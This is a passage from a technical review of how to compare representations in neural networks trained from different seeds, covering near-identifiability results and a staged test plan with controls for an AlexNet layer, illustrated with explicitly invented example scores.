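These replies leave a basic difficulty for the task explanation, which is that the number of required axes depends on the loss. After one epoch the loss is still high, so the task requires fewer axes than it will later, and the theorem guarantees less. The guarantee gets stronger as the loss falls. If the measured alignment doesn't also rise, the task's demands probably didn't produce it. The theorems could still be correct, because they apply to networks that are already close to weak alignment, and the deep layers of the measured networks may never have come close enough.

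A more direct test would vary task difficulty while keeping the images and architecture the same. One could train some pairs of networks to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet categories and others to distinguish only animals from objects. Under contravariance, the pairs trained on the harder task should match better. Yamins and Nayebi cite a result of this kind for recurrent networks, in which harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained copies more similar, even as their weights became more different.

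### Near-identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine it completely. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of identifiability for representations. A representation is *statistically identifiable* if every successful training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation. It is *structurally identifiable* if every such run also recovers the true factors behind the data, such as the position and size of an object. Networks trained from different seeds could learn identical representations that differ from the true factors, so comparing seeds concerns only statistical identifiability.

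Exact agreement is unrealistic, so the definition allows an error $\varepsilon$. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the representations from any two runs that reach the lowest possible loss. They are *$\varepsilon$-nearly identifiable* up to a class of transformations if some $h$ in that class satisfies

$$\lVert f - h\circ f' \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The mapping tests use the same classes, for example permutations, rotations or linear maps. The norm is the largest error on any input (apart from a set of probability zero), which is stricter than an average.

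Nelson and colleagues prove a result for intermediate layers. If training fixes a network's outputs, an intermediate layer is nearly identifiable up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with

$$\varepsilon = c_D\,\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta.$$

Here $c_D$ and $\Delta$ don't depend on the model, and $1+L$ limits how much the later layers locally stretch or shrink distances. If they preserve distances exactly, $L$ is 0 and the error vanishes. The square root is already 0.46 for $L = 0.1$ and 1.73 for $L = 1$.

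This condition is a poor fit for ordinary classifiers. ReLU maps all negative values to zero, so it can reduce the distance between two different inputs to zero, and then no finite $L$ exists. A classifier must also give similar outputs for very different pictures of dogs. Nelson and colleagues tested the prediction on small autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of removing them. As predicted, networks whose decoders distorted distances less agreed better across seeds.

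#### Measured errors

They also measured how closely pairs of existing models agreed. The table gives the average error after the best transformation of each kind, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two points in the representation. The rigid fit also allowed an overall change of scale. Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of their input. One of the two pairs combined models of different sizes.

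| Pair of models | Permutation | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For ResNet-18, the only convolutional design in the table, a rigid transformation removed 46% of the error left by permutation, and a linear one removed 54%. Rotation therefore accounted for most of the improvement, as in the networks of Kapoor and colleagues. The masked autoencoders gained much more from a linear transformation.

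The errors are harder to judge without knowing the error from predicting the average activation for every image. That baseline is at most 0.71 on this scale, and probably lower, so the 0.382 for ResNet-18 could be a moderate match or hardly any match at all.

These numbers also provide little evidence about conv4, a middle convolutional layer, because they probably come from other kinds of layers. The label for the ResNet-18 pair includes "fc", the usual abbreviation for a fully connected layer, so that comparison probably took place at the end of the network. The theory for language models like Pythia concerns the layer before the output, and masked autoencoders are normally compared at the output of their encoder.

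Nelson and colleagues also looked for matching axes without fitting one network to the other, by applying independent component analysis (ICA) to each network separately. ICA rescales a representation, then rotates it towards axes whose values are as statistically independent as possible. For ResNet-18 this reduced the error from 0.382 to 0.312, which is 40% of the improvement from the best rigid fit. The two copies therefore share some preferred directions that don't correspond to single units. A researcher who can't find a unit's counterpart among the units of the second copy could also look among these directions.

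## A test plan for one layer, with a worked example

A poor match can have several causes at once, so no single test can show whether the mapping is too simple or the content is different. The plan below runs the tests in a fixed order on one layer, in this example the 384-unit conv4 layer of an AlexNet like those of Li and colleagues. It's important to write down the predictions first, because a researcher can explain almost any single score either way afterwards.

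The plan needs several copies of the network trained from different seeds, a few copies with twice as many channels, and one network of the same design trained on another task, such as recognising scenes. The steps for a pair of copies A and B are:

1. Record pre-activations and post-activations at the centre of each channel for the same images, and set a fifth of the images aside for scoring.
2. Run the two controls with a known answer, described below. If either fails, repair the procedure before looking at real pairs.
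3. Match the units one to one, then repeat the matching after a random rotation of A.
4. Fit a linear mapping between pre-activations and another between post-activations.
5. Fit the activation-aware transform, which takes a weighted sum of A's pre-activations, applies ReLU and compares the result with B's outputs.
6. Train a neural network on the same task as in step 5, to estimate the ceiling for nonlinear mappings.
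7. Predict B's units from the features of an SAE trained on A, and stitch the two networks together by direct matching.
8. Look for whatever remains unexplained in neighbouring layers, in further seeds and in the wider copies.

Steps 5 and 6 must use the same inputs. ReLU discards negative values, so a ceiling network that received only A's outputs would have less information than the activation-aware transform and could score below it.

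The linear fit in step 4 should never do worse than the matching in step 3, but with an ordinary ridge penalty it can, because the penalty shrinks all weights towards zero. Avitan and Golan solved a similar problem in fitting vision models to human choices by shrinking the mapping towards a multiple of the identity matrix. The equivalent for two networks with differently ordered units is to shrink towards a multiple of the best permutation $P$, with the penalty $\lambda\lVert M - \gamma P\rVert^2$. When images are scarce, the linear mapping then stays close to the one-to-one matching.

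### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If the mapping was too simple | If the networks learned different things |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Low | Low |
| Linear, before the activation | Close to the score for a rotated copy of A | Close to the score for the other-task network |
| Activation-aware | Much higher than a linear mapping between post-activations | Only slightly higher |
| Nonlinear ceiling | High for B, low for the other-task network | About equally low for both |
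| SAE features | Better than the features of an untrained SAE, if superposition is the reason | No better |
| Stitching | The combined network is nearly as accurate as B | Accuracy drops, unless B makes little use of the missing content |
| More seeds | The best mapping predicts a given unit about equally well from every copy | It predicts some units well from some copies and badly from others |
| Greater width | The permutation score rises towards the ceiling, which changes little | The ceiling stays low, or rises because wider copies learn more of the same features |

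The permutation row has the same prediction in both columns, so a low permutation score can't distinguish between the two explanations. The predictions in the linear row depend on superposition being mild. If it is heavy, even the fit between pre-activations can be poor for two networks with the same features, and the decision then depends on the ceiling and the SAE.

Yamins and Nayebi show that if the affine fits at two adjacent layers become increasingly accurate over a series of network pairs, the units that the task uses eventually match one to one. In a larger set of pairs, those with a smaller linear error at both conv4 and conv5, measured before the activation, should therefore have higher permutation scores. If the error is tiny and units still don't match, the task probably doesn't use them.

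### Controls with a known answer

#### Planted sameness

This test multiplies the conv4 pre-activations of a copy of A by a random rotation, then applies ReLU. Kapoor and colleagues drew their rotations by QR decomposition so that every rotation was equally likely, and the same method works here. The rotated copy has the same content as A, so the correct verdict is that one-to-one matching was too simple. The permutation score should be near chance, while the linear fit before the activation and the activation-aware transform should each explain nearly all the variance.

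Stitching needs a different control because the later layers of the copy can't use rotated activations. We can instead stitch A to a copy of itself with reordered units.

#### Planted difference

Replace a known share $q$ of the copy's channels with conv4 channels from the other-task network, shown the same images. Rotate the remaining channels among themselves so that one-to-one matching can't simply find them. A will still predict the foreign channels to some extent, since both networks detect things like edges and textures, so their expected score isn't zero. It is the score $f$ that A reaches when predicting the other-task network alone. With $c$ for the score on the rotated copy, the average over all channels should be

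$$s = (1-q)\,c + q f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{c-s}{c-f}.$$

If $c = 1.00$, $f = 0.22$ and 30% of the channels are foreign, the average score should be about 0.77. The scores of single units should form two groups, one near 1.00 and one near 0.22. Shares of 10% and 50% are also worth testing, to check that the estimate of $q$ follows the true share.

A harder version scales all the channels to the same variance and rotates them together before ReLU, so that every unit is part A and part foreign. If A can't predict any of the foreign part, the linear fit before ReLU should explain about 70% of the variance. After ReLU, the activation-aware transform would explain only about 62%, assuming that pre-activations are normally distributed and units are active half of the time. The missing share therefore looks larger after ReLU, and the estimate before ReLU is the better one.

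#### What counts as passing

The procedure passes if it repeatedly gives the right verdict on both controls. Avitan and Golan describe the rate of correct answers in such tests as a generalisation of statistical power. If each run uses new rotations and new foreign channels, 20 correct verdicts in 20 runs show with 95% confidence only that the procedure is right at least 86% of the time. Raising that lower bound to 95% would take 59 correct verdicts in 59 runs.

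Each layer and each set of images needs its own controls. *System identification of neural systems* (Han et al., 2023) found that success at identifying architectures varied a lot with the target network and the images. It also found that AlexNet predicted brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A raw score is hard to interpret without the scores that the same mapping gets on a pair that should match and on a pair that shouldn't.

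### The worked example

All the scores below are invented. They are shares of variance explained on held-out images when predicting each target from A, averaged over units.

| Mapping | Rotated copy of A | B | Other-task network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Linear, between post-activations | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Activation-aware | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Nonlinear ceiling | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.26 |

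One-to-one matching leaves 0.80 of B's variance unexplained. The linear mapping explains a further 0.35, or 44% of this mismatch, by combining several units. The activation-aware transform explains another 0.25 (31%) by allowing for ReLU. The ceiling network explains another 0.03 (4%), perhaps because of superposition, and 0.17 (21%) remains unexplained.

Going from a permutation to a linear mapping raises the score even for the other-task network, which is much less similar, by 0.15. This could be because all vision networks have a lot in common, or because a linear mapping is flexible enough to imitate some content that A lacks. In either case, only 0.20 of B's 0.35 gain is specific to copies of the same network. For the activation-aware step, 0.23 of the 0.25 gain is specific to copies, which makes it the most convincing of the three gains. The ceiling network raises the score slightly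 more for the other-task network (0.04) than for B (0.03), so its gain isn't evidence of further shared content.

The rotated copy has exactly A's content, yet it scores only 0.60 with a linear mapping between post-activations. B's score of 0.55 is therefore close to the most that this mapping could show, and is not evidence that the networks share only about half of their content.

How much of the gain each step accounts for depends on whether the scores are measured before or after ReLU. If pre-activations are normally distributed and units are active half of the time, a permutation score of 0.20 after ReLU corresponds to about 0.27 before it, and an activation-aware score of 0.80 corresponds to a linear score of about 0.85. With scores measured before ReLU, nearly the whole gain would come from combining units, and none from allowing for the activation function. The percentages apply to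 a particular sequence of tests and aren't fixed properties of the layer.

#### Why the last 0.17 is not yet proof of uniqueness

An average of 0.83 could mean that A explains 319 of B's units perfectly and the other 65 not at all, or that it explains 83% of every unit. The first case would produce two groups of scores, like the planted difference, and give a list of units to investigate. In the second case, B may have no features that A lacks, only small differences in how each unit responds. The unexplained 0.17 also corresponds to only about 0.13 before ReLU, under the same assumptions as before.

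Further tests can then account for parts of the 0.17. Continuing with invented numbers:

- The ceiling network scored 0.97 on the rotated copy, where a perfect mapping exists. About 0.03 may therefore come from imperfect training.
- Doubling the number of images raises the score for B by 0.02.
- Adding A's conv3 and conv5 as predictors explains another 0.04, beyond what untrained layers would add.
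- Of the remaining 0.08, ten further copies of the network explain half. Those features are ones that some seeds learn and others don't.

That leaves 0.04 that none of the 11 networks explains. It might be unique to B, learned by one copy in ten, or still missed by the mapping. The separate 0.04 explained by other copies is better evidence of non-convergence, because the same kind of mapping recovered that content from some networks but not from A.

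We can use stitching to test whether the difference matters for the task. If B's accuracy drops by only half a percentage point when it receives A's mapped activations, B makes little use of most of the 0.17 when it classifies ordinary images, though it may use some of it for rare ones.

### A layer that diverged and a layer that stays undecided

The next two layers are also invented, and the scores for the rotated copy are the same as before.

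| Mapping | Diverged layer: B | Diverged layer: other task | Undecided layer: B | Undecided layer: other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Linear, between post-activations | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Activation-aware | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Nonlinear ceiling | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

To compare layers, one can work out where B falls between the two controls:

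$$t = \frac{s-f}{c-f}.$$

Here $s$ is the score for B, $f$ the score for the other-task network and $c$ the score for the rotated copy. A value of 0 means B is no closer to A than the other-task network is, and 1 means B matches A as well as the rotated copy does. For the ceiling network, $t$ is 0.80 in the first example, 0.08 in the diverged layer and 0.24 in the undecided one.

In the diverged layer, more flexible mappings barely help, although they work on the rotated copy. B has hardly more in common with A than a scene classifier does. If more images don't raise the score and A's SAE features predict B no better than those of an untrained SAE, non-convergence is by far the more likely explanation. It would be further supported if unit scores differed greatly from one copy to another.

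In the undecided layer, the ceiling network explains 0.75 of the variance, but it also explains 0.68 for a network trained on another task, so most of its success may come from its flexibility. The less flexible activation-aware transform explains only 0.45. The copies may share a good deal in a form that only a nonlinear mapping can recover, or they may share little and the ceiling network is computing B's features itself.

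The small distance between the controls also makes $t$ unreliable here. An error of 0.03 in the score for B changes $t$ by 0.10, compared with 0.04 in the first example. More images would reduce the error but wouldn't make the ceiling network more specific. A better next step is to try either a more restricted nonlinear mapping, such as one that uses A's SAE features, or a set of images on which the two tasks require different features.

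### When to stop

The thresholds below are judgement calls, and one should adjust them on the controls before looking at real pairs.

- **Stop and conclude that the mapping was too simple** when a mapping explains at least 95% of the variance in the rotated copy, comes within 0.05 of that score on B, and scores at least 0.30 lower on the other-task network than on B. The strictest mapping that achieves this describes how the two layers are related. Thobani and colleagues use the same principle to choose mappings between brains.
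- **Stop and conclude that the content differs** when $t$ is below 0.2 for both the activation-aware transform and the ceiling network, and neither SAE features, neighbouring layers nor twice as many images raise the score for B by more than 0.02. This conclusion applies only to the mappings tested.
- **Stop without a verdict** when the ceiling network scores at least 0.10 higher on B than the activation-aware transform does, but gains just as much on the other-task network. Relaxing the mapping further would only make the two harder to tell apart.

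The first example meets none of these conditions for the layer as a whole. The linear mapping between post-activations comes within 0.05 of its score on the rotated copy, but that score is only 0.60, so we can't tell from it whether the rest of the content is shared. The activation-aware transform and the ceiling network do well enough on the rotated copy, but they score 0.20 and 0.14 lower on B than on the copy. However, $t$ is far too high to conclude that the content is different, and the ceiling network adds only 0.03. The sensible conclusion is that the mapping caused most of the mismatch, and the rest goes on to step 8 unit by unit.

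### How many images and seeds

For a linear mapping with 384 units and $R^2 = 0.55$, noise in the weights lowers the score on new images by about 0.02 when the mapping is fitted on 10,000 images and by about 0.004 with 40,000. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images are therefore enough for the linear fits, with 40,000 for fitting and 10,000 for scoring. The ceiling network needs far more images, and Thobani and colleagues used a million. Fitting it on 250,000 and 500,000 as well would show whether the score is still rising.

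Adding Procrustes alignment between steps 3 and 4 requires particular care if the same images are used for fitting and scoring. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) shows that the rotation can overfit and make two networks look too similar. In the worst case analysed there, the error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of images. For two unrelated layers of 384 uncorrelated units, this works out to an apparent similarity of 0.17 with 10,000 images and 0.08 with 40,000, when the true value is zero.

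Five copies are a reasonable start. They give ten pairs, but the pairs aren't independent because each network appears in four of them. To estimate the uncertainty, one can leave out one network at a time and see how much the average changes.

Testing claims about rare features requires more copies. A feature that one copy in ten learns requires about 30 copies, and one that a quarter of copies learn requires 11.

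The number of shuffles for the chance baseline also matters when testing many layers. Gröger and colleagues calculate the p-value as

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K+1},$$

where $K$ is the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, $p$ can't fall below 0.005. A simple correction for testing 16 layers requires 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which takes at least 319 shuffles.

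### Layers of different width and noise

Raw scores for a 384-unit layer and a 768-unit layer aren't comparable, so each layer needs its own controls, and the comparison should use $t$. With twice as many units, the wider layer also needs about twice as many images for a linear fit, and between two and four times as many for Procrustes alignment, according to the bounds of Pospisil and colleagues.

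Procrustes alignment requires layers of equal width, so Wu and colleagues add silent units to the smaller layer until the widths match. If a 384-unit layer is padded to match a 768-unit layer, it can still fill only 384 of the 768 dimensions after rotation, so its score may be low just because the wider layer uses more of them. Linear fits in both directions can show whether that is the reason.

Soft matching can also penalise a layer for having extra units. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla simulated a reference layer of 100 units and two candidates. The first candidate had all 100 reference units plus 60 units of pure noise, and the second had 100 units, of which 80 matched the reference. Soft matching scored the second higher, by 0.415 to 0.339. Each of the first candidate's 160 units can receive only 1/160 of the weight, so at most 62.5% of the reference layer's weight can go to true partners,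 compared with 80% for the second candidate. Partial matching, which can leave units out, scored the first higher, by 0.715 to 0.645.

Cutting the wider layer down to a random sample of its units also biases CKA, by an amount that depends on the layer's geometry. Chun and Canatar (2025) show this in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* and provide a corrected estimator.

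Noise matters only for networks whose responses vary from run to run, such as the softplus networks of Thobani and colleagues. For noisy targets, they split the repeated runs into two halves and fit the mapping to each half separately. With $b_1$ and $b_2$ for a unit's average responses in the two halves, and $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$ for the predictions fitted to them, the corrected correlation is essentially

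$$r = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\hat b_1, b_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{corr}(\hat b_1,\hat b_2)\;\mathrm{corr}(b_1,b_2)}}.$$

If the raw correlation is 0.72 and both correlations under the root are 0.90, the corrected value is 0.80. This correction accounts for noise in the target but not in the source, and Thobani and colleagues call source noise a major open challenge. In an artificial network, one can reduce source noise by averaging more runs. For Procrustes alignment, Pospisil and colleagues show that two runs per image are enough. The noise is independent between runs, so it cancels on average when one multiplies responses from different runs.
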